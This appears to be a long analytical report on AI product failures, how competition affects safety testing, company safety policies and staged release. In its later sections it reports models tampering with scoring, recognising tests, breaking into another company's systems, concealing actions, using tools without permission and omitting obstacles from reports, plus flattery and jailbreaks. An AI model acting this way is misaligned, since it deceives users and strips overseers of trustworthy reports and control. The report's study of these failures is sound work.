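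Companies have both withdrawn and kept products after blaming users for provoking their failures. Microsoft withdrew Tay, although it blamed the failure on a coordinated attack. Google blamed some of the failures of AI Overviews on people trying to cause them, and kept the product. Meta kept Muse even though its own employees, not attackers, had reported the faults internally. An attack can be a reason to keep a product, since ordinary customers may not meet the fault, but it can also make withdrawal more urgent, because the attackers will return once the product is restored.

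Competition explains the cases better, though not perfectly. Bing Chat, AI Overviews, Grok and Muse all had close rivals when they failed, while Tay and Galactica had few or none available to the public. But Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for six months in 2024, even though users could get such images from OpenAI or Midjourney. Companies can apparently tolerate losing one feature more easily than losing a whole product while rivals are gaining customers.

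The product's importance to its maker best fits the pattern of which products were withdrawn and which were repaired. The table omits the Google Earth and Instagram features because too little is known about them.

| Product | Outcome | Place in the company's business |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Withdrawn | Experiment |
| Lee Luda | Withdrawn | A start-up's main new product |
| Galactica | Withdrawn | Research demonstration |
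| Gemini's images of people | Withdrawn | One feature of a chatbot |
| Apple's news summaries | Withdrawn | One feature of a phone |
| Bing Chat | Repaired | Centre of a bid for search advertising |
| AI Overviews | Repaired | Top of Google's main product |
| Grok | Repaired | xAI's main product |
| Muse | Repaired | Centre of a plan for billions in AI revenue |

Lee Luda is the only exception. Scatter Lab was a small company facing a privacy investigation, and it may have had little choice.

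The models of release dates suggest why a product's importance would matter. A company with a faulty product on sale can compare the cost of another week of failures with the cost of a week off the market. Suppose that bad publicity costs it $1 million a week. The company should withdraw a demonstration that brings in $100,000 worth of goodwill a week, but it should keep a product that brings in $10 million on sale and repair it as fast as it can. It therefore accepts a higher error rate in the more valuable product. A close rival widens the difference, because customers who leave during a withdrawal may not return.

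This calculation leaves out harm that the company doesn't pay for. Companies are least willing to withdraw their most valuable products, which generally have the most users and so can do the most harm while they stay faulty.

Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. When a company can stop a failure by removing one piece of a product, it usually does, as Google did with Gemini's images and Meta with Muse's chat sharing. Similarly, OpenAI rolled back one version of GPT-4o and kept ChatGPT running. A piece is always less important than the whole, so any list of withdrawals will consist mostly of unimportant things, even if companies ignore revenue. The Gemini case could also be counted as a repair, since Google never withdrew the chatbot itself.

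Companies also withdraw AI products for reasons that have little to do with errors, so a closure is not necessarily evidence of a low tolerance for them. Сизов (2026), in *Кладовище проектів штучного інтелекту поступово збільшується*, lists several examples from 2026. OpenAI closed its video-sharing platform Sora in March, after high running costs and trouble keeping users, and ended its separate web browser in August after less than a year. It also reversed a redesign of ChatGPT that users found cluttered.

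Keeping a product can also turn out badly for the company. Character.ai, whose users talk with chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, stayed in business while families sued over teenagers' suicides and self-harm. It barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025 and agreed to settle several of the lawsuits in early 2026. Сизов reports that it filed for bankruptcy in October, citing legal, regulatory and operational obstacles. Its app was still running in mid-November. A study that ended a month after each public failure would have missed the bankruptcy.

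These cases are a poor sample of AI failures because all of them became public. Outsiders know about Muse's stray messages because Reuters obtained internal posts. The sample omits faults that companies fixed before outsiders noticed them and models that companies withheld before launch. It also omits false answers that users believed, which may be the most common failures. The sample therefore favours errors that look ridiculous or shocking in a screenshot, such as glue on a pizza, over less obvious ones, such as a slightly wrong dose of medicine.

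Nine products are also too few to establish why companies act as they do. A product's importance to its maker matches the outcome in eight of the nine cases. But if five possible explanations were all irrelevant, and each was as likely to be present as absent in any case, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one of them matched the outcomes, or their exact opposite, in at least eight cases. The explanations considered here also overlap, since a product that matters to its maker tends to have rivals, more users and more engineers available to repair it.

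## Evidence that competition shortened testing

Most of the AI products that companies kept on sale after public failures had close rivals. If rivalry also affects launches, it should influence how long companies test their products before release and how seriously they take the results. Employees, outside testers and the companies' own policies offer evidence, but they can't all establish the same things. For example, a tester knows how many days she had with a model, but usually not why managers chose the launch date.

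### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 led Google's leaders to declare a "code red" that December. The company also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in January, citing The New York Times. At Meta, according to one employee, staff shared memos urging faster approval of AI products. The green lane is the most direct sign that a company meant to shorten its reviews because of a rival, but the proposal doesn't show how much time Google saved.

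Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, uses internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers to describe the March 2023 launch of Google's chatbot, Bard. Before the launch, one employee who tried Bard called it "a pathological liar", and another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February, an employee used an internal message group to plead against the launch, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the note.

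Bloomberg also described a December 2022 meeting at which Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told its members that they might have to compromise so that products could come out faster. Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. Gennai said that child safety would still require 100%, but that for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, the company might not need 99%, and "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. Her remark is rare evidence of someone inside an AI company linking a lower threshold to the need for speed, although a readiness score is not an error rate and the remark doesn't establish that Google adopted the lower figure.

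*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation published earlier that month and reprinted by Communications Today, draws on accounts from 15 current and former employees and on documents from both companies. Google launched Bard although two reviewers on Gennai's team had recommended blocking it. Two people familiar with the process said that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had made the decision.

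Rivalry may explain only part of why Google released Bard after holding back an earlier chatbot. The Times heard a recording in which Gennai told her staff that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had called AI "the company priority" and told executives to "get in line". Her account is second-hand, but she gave it to colleagues, not to a reporter. Google had judged a similar chatbot, Meena, too risky to release in 2020, according to three people with knowledge of the process, yet it released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. The technology changed in between, and Google says that it gave Bard guardrails and disclaimers and limited its release.

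In March 2023, a month after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to "worry about things that can be fixed later", because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term. Schillace explicitly gave competition as the reason for releasing first, but he sent the email too late for it to explain the launch of Bing Chat.

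Microsoft made some of its other decisions before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided that summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest AI ethics teams to other groups, though Natasha Crampton, its head of responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics. These decisions were not reactions to ChatGPT's success, but Microsoft may still have been racing Google for search advertising.

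Employees who object to a launch have more reason to talk to reporters than those who approve of it. Bloomberg did find some Google employees who thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Neither investigation reported how many days Google or Microsoft spent testing, so both are better evidence that managers overrode warnings than that managers shortened testing.

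### Days instead of months at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but was giving them only days with o3, which it was about to release. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), a summary of the story, adds that GPT-4's testers discovered some concerning abilities only after two months. One person testing o3 called the change "a recipe for disaster".

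The story relied on eight people. TechBriefly describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers, while *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes them only as familiar with the matter, so some may not have run the tests themselves. Those who did would know how long they had, but much less about tests that other teams were running.

OpenAI's safety report for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, gives one longer testing period. It says that work by METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, "spanned 15 days" and used earlier versions of the two models. That is about a twelfth of six months, but six months is a demanding standard for o3. OpenAI had already released a smaller version of that model, so testers didn't have to start from nothing.

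The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition for the shorter tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals, and TechBriefly also mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nobody in these accounts describes a meeting or message in which managers shortened the tests because of competition, though the people who blamed it could well be right. A company eager for revenue might do the same without a rival. Windows Central recalled that Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, had already left after disagreeing with its leaders over safety. He complained that the company had put products ahead of safety.

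OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, critics also objected that OpenAI was testing checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, and OpenAI answered that these were nearly identical to the final versions. Critics also complained that OpenAI had run some specialized misuse tests only on older models. These tests involve retraining a model to see how dangerous it could become, and OpenAI said that no common standard requires them.

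Four days after the story, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave another reason for quicker tests. It said OpenAI can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has built automated tests that can keep up, alongside slower expert reviews. A company that releases six modest updates a year instead of one big model can't spend six months testing each, and it may not need to. Part of the fall in testing time from months to days could therefore come from smaller changes between models. But competition may also be why a company releases updates so often.

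### What outside testers say

According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Short tests of what a model can do therefore tend to make it look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

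Even so, METR found a serious fault within 15 days. The model o3 cheated in about 1% of its attempts at tasks, and on one task it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR acknowledged that its tests would not detect some other kinds of harmful behaviour, and All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* reports METR's view that testing a model's abilities before launch is not enough on its own. More days of testing would have helped with the scores but would not have answered that objection.

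Like OpenAI, Anthropic has given outside testers little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In other cases, outside testers have had from no time before release to more than 20 working days. With more time, testers can design tests for a particular model, fix tests that break and repeat surprising results, which helps them avoid both false alarms and missed dangers. But longer testing also takes up the company's staff and may interfere with its release schedule.

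Charnock and colleagues argue for more access but note that some recent evaluators had more time than before, so the time outsiders get has not consistently shrunk from one model to the next.

By July 2026, some testers were again reporting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests even in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

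That dependence affects how much weight the complaints deserve. A tester who might lose access has a reason to understate problems, but testers also want more time, access and money, which gives them a reason to overstate them. Axios doesn't say which companies cut testing time or by how much, so its article can't establish a trend.

Some of the difficulties in testing would exist without competition. Bigger tests cost more to run. One testing company wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test using unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

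Longer testing before launch would also come too late to prevent some harms. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that companies should test models while still training them, because a badly behaved model can already do harm then.

### Policies that refer to competitors

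OpenAI and Anthropic both address competitors' actions in their safety policies. OpenAI's framework covers AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. In the April 2025 update, the company wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

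In 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of how it handles the most serious risks. The clause permits weaker safeguards, not shorter tests, but it makes the amount of severe risk OpenAI will accept depend partly on what its rivals do. Because OpenAI must announce any adjustment, outsiders should be able to tell if it uses the clause.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The new version drops that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

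The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, before any particular rival had forced it to choose.

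Anthropic replaced the old pledge with commitments that depend on where its competitors stand. The first two rows below apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
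| Every competitor with such a model has strong protections | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| One competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these cases involves a close competitor with weak protections, which is where a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. This resembles the race models, in which a team gives up precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

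The policy would at least leave a record. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must publish what it knows about those competitors' abilities and protections. Its board and a separate trust must also approve the decision.

The companies' policies are good evidence of the reasons they give in public but weaker evidence of their motives, since blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting that a pause would cost too much revenue. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulation, which is a convenient belief for a company that doesn't want to slow down, whether or not it is true.

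Neither policy limits ordinary errors, so both are evidence about how companies treat severe risks, not false answers.

### Does less time mean more failures?

OpenAI has a good point about automation. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers, testers need to examine about 300,000. A team that reads 500 a day would need 600 days, while an automated system could do it in a few days or less. When a company knows what a failure looks like and has a reliable way to detect it, a week of automated testing can easily find more failures than six months of reading.

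Automation helps much less with failures that nobody has thought of. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its worrying abilities, and faster computers would not necessarily have helped them work out what to look for. Thirteen days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI began to release the flattering version of GPT-4o. None of its automated tests measured sycophancy, so running them for another month would not have revealed the problem. More time might have helped the expert testers who felt uneasy about the model to identify what was wrong.

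Less frequent testing can be more thorough. In 2024 Anthropic changed its rules to require a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model instead of three. It had found that the three-month interval forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

Reported bugs in Firefox did not clearly rise when Mozilla sped up its releases and narrowed its testing, which gives some reason for optimism about AI products. However, browser crashes are easier to notice than a chatbot's false answers.

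### Did a rival cause it?

AI companies launch models so frequently that launches will often fall close together by chance. If a company has three rivals that each launch a model every 60 days on average, at random times, about half of the company's launches will come within two weeks after a rival's. Companies may also launch close together because the same advances in chips and training methods reach them all at about the same time.

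*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) sets out how rivalry could weaken testing. A lab that can guess when its rivals will release a model has a soft deadline, which pressures it to keep evaluations short and predictable. In the paper's model, market pressure also reduces investment in new tests, so evaluators take longer to notice that AI has crossed a danger threshold. This result is theoretical, and the paper describes only tentative evidence that it is happening in the real market.

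*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support for the idea that people take more risks in response to a rival. In the experiment, 338 people played a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

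Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with the odds rising by a factor of roughly 1.8 or 1.9 in the fullest versions of the analysis. Players who were ahead took fewer risks and those who had fallen behind took more, though the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

The findings about opponents came from exploratory analysis, not from the predictions the experiment set out to test. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect how safely they played. The data supported neither prediction. Every player also had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved alone. Some would presumably have chosen the unsafe option anyway,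 since it paid more.

Competition can also encourage more testing, when customers leave a company whose products fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, notes that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can offset the pressure to cut corners. It concludes that researchers need to establish competition's effects on evaluation and timing separately in each setting. The reporting on Google in early 2023 makes a fairly strong case that a rival led the company to lower its standards for release. There is good evidence that OpenAI's testers had little time in 2025, but weaker evidence that rivals were the reason.

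### The study that is missing

No published study appears to relate the time that AI companies spend testing, or the gap between a rival's launch and their own, to the failures that follow. Researchers who wanted to do one would need the following for each launch:

- the planned launch date, every change to it and the reason that managers gave at the time
- the days, staff hours and computing power that went into each test, and which version of the model the testers had
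- the faults that testers found, including any that the company decided not to fix
- failures after launch by a fixed definition, counted per million conversations over the same number of weeks.

Companies hold nearly all of this information. Outsiders can see launch dates and the incidents that reach the news, but comparing only those could easily mislead. Companies may test a model for longer because it looks dangerous, so the models tested longest could have the most incidents. Popular products also produce more reported incidents than obscure ones with the same failure rate.

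A rival's surprise launch would be the best chance to isolate the effect of competition, because it changes the pressure on a company without changing the model it is testing. Researchers could compare every model that was partway through testing when such a launch happened with models that reached the same stage in quieter months. If competition shortens testing, the first group should be released sooner after that stage. If shorter testing does harm, that group should also fail more often. ChatGPT's launch was such a surprise, and Google presumably has records of what it had planned for its own chatbot before then.

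The number of launches would limit what researchers could learn from incident counts. Suppose 20% of models have a serious incident after normal testing and 40% after rushed testing. Researchers would need about 80 launches of each kind to have a good chance of detecting even that large a difference. If the leading companies together released 40 major models a year, half of them rushed, this would take four years. Measured failure rates could give an answer sooner because they would also reveal slight declines that didn't make the news.

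## Arguments for staged release of more capable systems

A company that wants fewer failures at launch can test for longer or change who gets the product first. In a *staged release*, it widens access to a system in steps and decides at each step whether to continue. A canary release is a similar process for ordinary software changes, but it usually takes hours or days and starts with an arbitrary share of users. A staged release of a powerful AI model can last for months, and the company chooses the first users because it trusts them or because they most need a head start.

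### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument for staging the release of more capable systems has four premises:

- some failures cannot be undone
- more capable systems can cause more of these failures
- tests before launch miss some faults
- limited access reveals those faults at a lower cost than general release.

Fast release is fairly safe in ordinary software when engineers can notice and reverse faults quickly. But some failures do permanent damage, and a quick repair then protects only the people the fault has not yet reached. For example, a company can restore an earlier model within a day, but it can't make stolen medical records private again.

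More capable systems generally make fewer ordinary mistakes, but their worst failures can be more serious and more permanent. GPT-6 Astra invents facts less often than the models before it. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra, given suitable tools, can also discover and exploit new flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human direction. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but each failure does ten times as much damage, total damage rises fivefold.

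Tests clearly miss some faults, as they did with the flattery in GPT-4o. The premise about limited access is the weakest, because it holds only if the fault appears in the first group, somebody recognizes it and the company acts. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o was a kind of first stage, and the users in it liked the model. Suppose that a share s of the possible harm happens during the first stage, and that the stage has a chance d of exposing the fault in time for the company to fix it. As a share of the harm from releasing to everyone at once, the average harm that remains is

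remaining harm = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

If a company first releases a system to 1% of users and catches 80% of its faults before releasing it to everyone else, about 21% of the harm that an immediate full release would cause remains. Shrinking the first group to 0.1% of users only lowers this to about 20%, but catching 95% of the faults lowers it to 6%. The company therefore gains more from watching its first users closely than from having fewer of them.

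Staging also delays the benefits of a new model. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would do $1 billion of harm. With the same s of 1% and d of 80%, a three-week first stage would prevent about $40 million of harm on average. The delay is justified if it costs society less than that. But a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm would save only $4 million. If each week of delay loses it $10 million in sales, it would rather release the model to everyone at once.

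### The case for early and wide release

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing successive models to the public *iterative deployment*. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and adapt. It also argued that a company learns to make powerful systems safe by deploying weaker ones and correcting its mistakes.

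The argument about learning is persuasive because nobody can predict everything people will do with a chatbot. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o episode that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. It would not have learned this from a trial with fifty software companies. Such uses develop when many different people have a product for a long time, and they can make a harmless fault serious. Flattery, for example, matters much more when a user is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when she is choosing a name for a pet.

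The adaptation argument is that people can adjust to several small advances more easily than to one large one. A bank that hears slightly robotic fake voices on its phone lines can change its security checks before the fakes become perfect. If AI companies kept their models private for three years and then released the best one, the bank would have no such warning. Voters and lawmakers would also know less about what the technology can do.

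But people need time to adapt between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A school that revises its homework rules once a year can't keep up with that pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar objection about safety work in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow down the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

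A company can combine iterative deployment, in which the public gets a succession of models, with staged release, in which each model goes to a few users before it goes to many. The two approaches conflict mainly when the company has to decide how long the first few users should have a model to themselves.

### What a small trial can detect

A trial without failures shows less than it seems to. If each conversation has a chance p of failing and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The *95% upper bound* is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives

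(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would reach a billion in ten days.

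| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in a billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 30 |

The true rate may be much lower than the upper bound, or even zero. But a company that goes straight from 10,000 test conversations to the whole public is relying on luck to keep the number of errors well below 300,000.

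A company can use the same calculation to help decide how quickly to widen access. If n conversations produce no failures, a next stage with ten times as many should produce at most about 30 failures, however large n is, and one with a hundred times as many should produce at most about 300. Going from 10,000 conversations to a billion takes five tenfold steps, and the company can stop at any of them if failures appear. This is a strong argument for staging when one failure can reveal a fault and the company can then fix it.

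All this assumes that the company notices every failure. If it notices only a fraction q of them, the upper bound rises to about 3/(qn). A company that notices one failure in ten could see nothing wrong in 10,000 conversations even if the failure rate were 0.3%, or 3 million failures in a billion conversations.

### Slow, correlated and provoked harms

Even a very large trial would miss some harms that develop slowly. A person may come to rely on a chatbot for company over six months and gradually stop seeing friends. A two-week trial with a million users would give the company no information about the sixth month. Only a longer trial would help, and few companies would hold back a model for half a year to run one.

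Conversations may also fail together. Suppose 100 companies each have 100 conversations with a new model, and a fault depends on how a company has set up its computers. Either all of a company's conversations fail or none do, so the 10,000 conversations amount to only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. The problem is worse if one event can set off the fault everywhere. If thousands of firms use the same AI agent to manage payments, and it mishandles a kind of banking failure that has not yet happened, no trial before the first such failure will reveal the fault.

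Error rates measured in ordinary use also understate the risk from deliberate attacks, because attackers look for failures that ordinary users seldom meet. If a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests, an attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent, and can then share the wording with others. Microsoft had tested its chatbot Tay with varied groups of users, but a coordinated group on Twitter got it to post offensive messages within a day.

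Carefully vetting a system's first users reduces the risk of an attack, but a vetted group will reveal little about how attackers would use the system. If 1,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users are would-be attackers, a random 1% of users will include about ten of them, which may be enough to do serious damage. A vetted group might include none, but the company would still have to hire people to attack the system, and they may not think of everything that thousands of strangers would.

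A model may also behave better when it detects a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of OpenAI's safety report, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. A limited release has an advantage over laboratory tests here, because the first users send the model the same kind of requests that later users will.

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

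OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. When OpenAI announced it in February, it published only a version with 124 million parameters because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

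OpenAI used the time to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions, and the average scores, from the smallest of these to the largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI concluded that moving to the largest version added little risk of deception. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse by then. Its 2019 report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, was largely the work of a team led by Irene Solaiman.

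In August, two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Outsiders had therefore got around OpenAI's restrictions on the model in about six months.

Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, which was a weak model by later standards. OpenAI partly agrees. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 as unusually cautious for the system's apparent power. It explains that such caution made sense if powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump, but OpenAI now expects continuous improvement, in which it can learn from each system and apply the lessons to the next. Still, the absence of harm doesn't prove that staging was a mistake. The public lost little from the delay, and nobody could be sure in February 2019 what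 spammers would do.

Solaiman later described the options more fully in the 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. From least to most open, a company can keep a system entirely in-house, release it in stages, offer it through a website, give other companies' software access to it, let anyone download the model, or also publish its code and training data. More open release lets more outsiders study a model and reduces the developer's power, but it also gives the developer less control over misuse. A company can make a model more open later, but it can't take back one that people have downloaded.

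### Restricted models become a permanent tier

In the most prominent recent case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organizations were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. These findings support the concern behind the restriction but leave the benefit to defenders less certain.

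After a first stage of about two months, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic has kept releasing separate restricted and public versions since then. On 1 September it launched Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for chosen organizations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). In November it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

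This arrangement is no longer quite a staged release, because the public may never get what the first users have. It makes sense if some abilities will remain too dangerous for general use. But it gives a private company lasting power over who can use the strongest tools, and a small software firm may need help with security more than a large bank does. One complaint, in the same blog post, is that "every lab now has a model you can't use." The arrangement also changes what the company has to test, because the safety of the public version depends on filters that attackers can probe for as long as it is on sale.

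OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was slowing the release to do more testing because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. On 3 September, OpenAI began a phased release, starting with businesses that could use the model to fix their own security flaws (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

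OpenAI planned a short first stage. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get the model "in the coming days". A few days are enough to notice a crash or an obviously strange reply, but not to repair many of the flaws the model might find in a large company's software. OpenAI's more important restriction was to limit Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

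### The model that OpenAI did not release

Staged release works only if a company is willing to stop, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back.

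In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) reports that the model concealed what it had or had not done during a task in tests. It also used outside tools and services in ways its task did not call for, without asking permission. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That would have made both faults more dangerous, because a person who leaves an agent alone for a day depends on it to report honestly what it did.

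After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and in this case it kept that promise. It did so while competing closely with Anthropic and Google, which is good evidence that competition doesn't always force companies to release flawed models. However, OpenAI had less to lose than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. It gave up an improvement rather than its main product, much as other companies have withdrawn features more readily than whole products.

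CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". As with the company's other references to a bar, outsiders don't know where it is. "Quite" suggests that the model came close, but its rate of deception could have been slightly above the limit or twice the limit.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. Most of the changes Mowshowitz describes concern the protections around the models. OpenAI strengthened its internal security and its safeguards against misuse. After finding that the models had become easier to *jailbreak*, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, it also changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

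The evidence about honesty is mixed. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but were more likely to leave obstacles they had identified out of reports on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", apparently its name for this fault. Leaving out an obstacle is a milder failure than lying about an action, but it can mislead a user in the same way. For example, an agent might report that it has finished moving a company's files without mentioning that it couldn't open 200 of them.

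OpenAI's summary compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so it doesn't show how much deception fell between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. The comparison does fit the rough rule suggested by OpenAI's earlier launches, that a new model should not be clearly worse than the one it replaces. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have broken that rule on deception, and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly satisfied it. Mowshowitz objects that the rule weakens over time, because models get better at recognizing tests and their tasks get harder, so an unchanged score may hide a decline.

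### Risks inside the company

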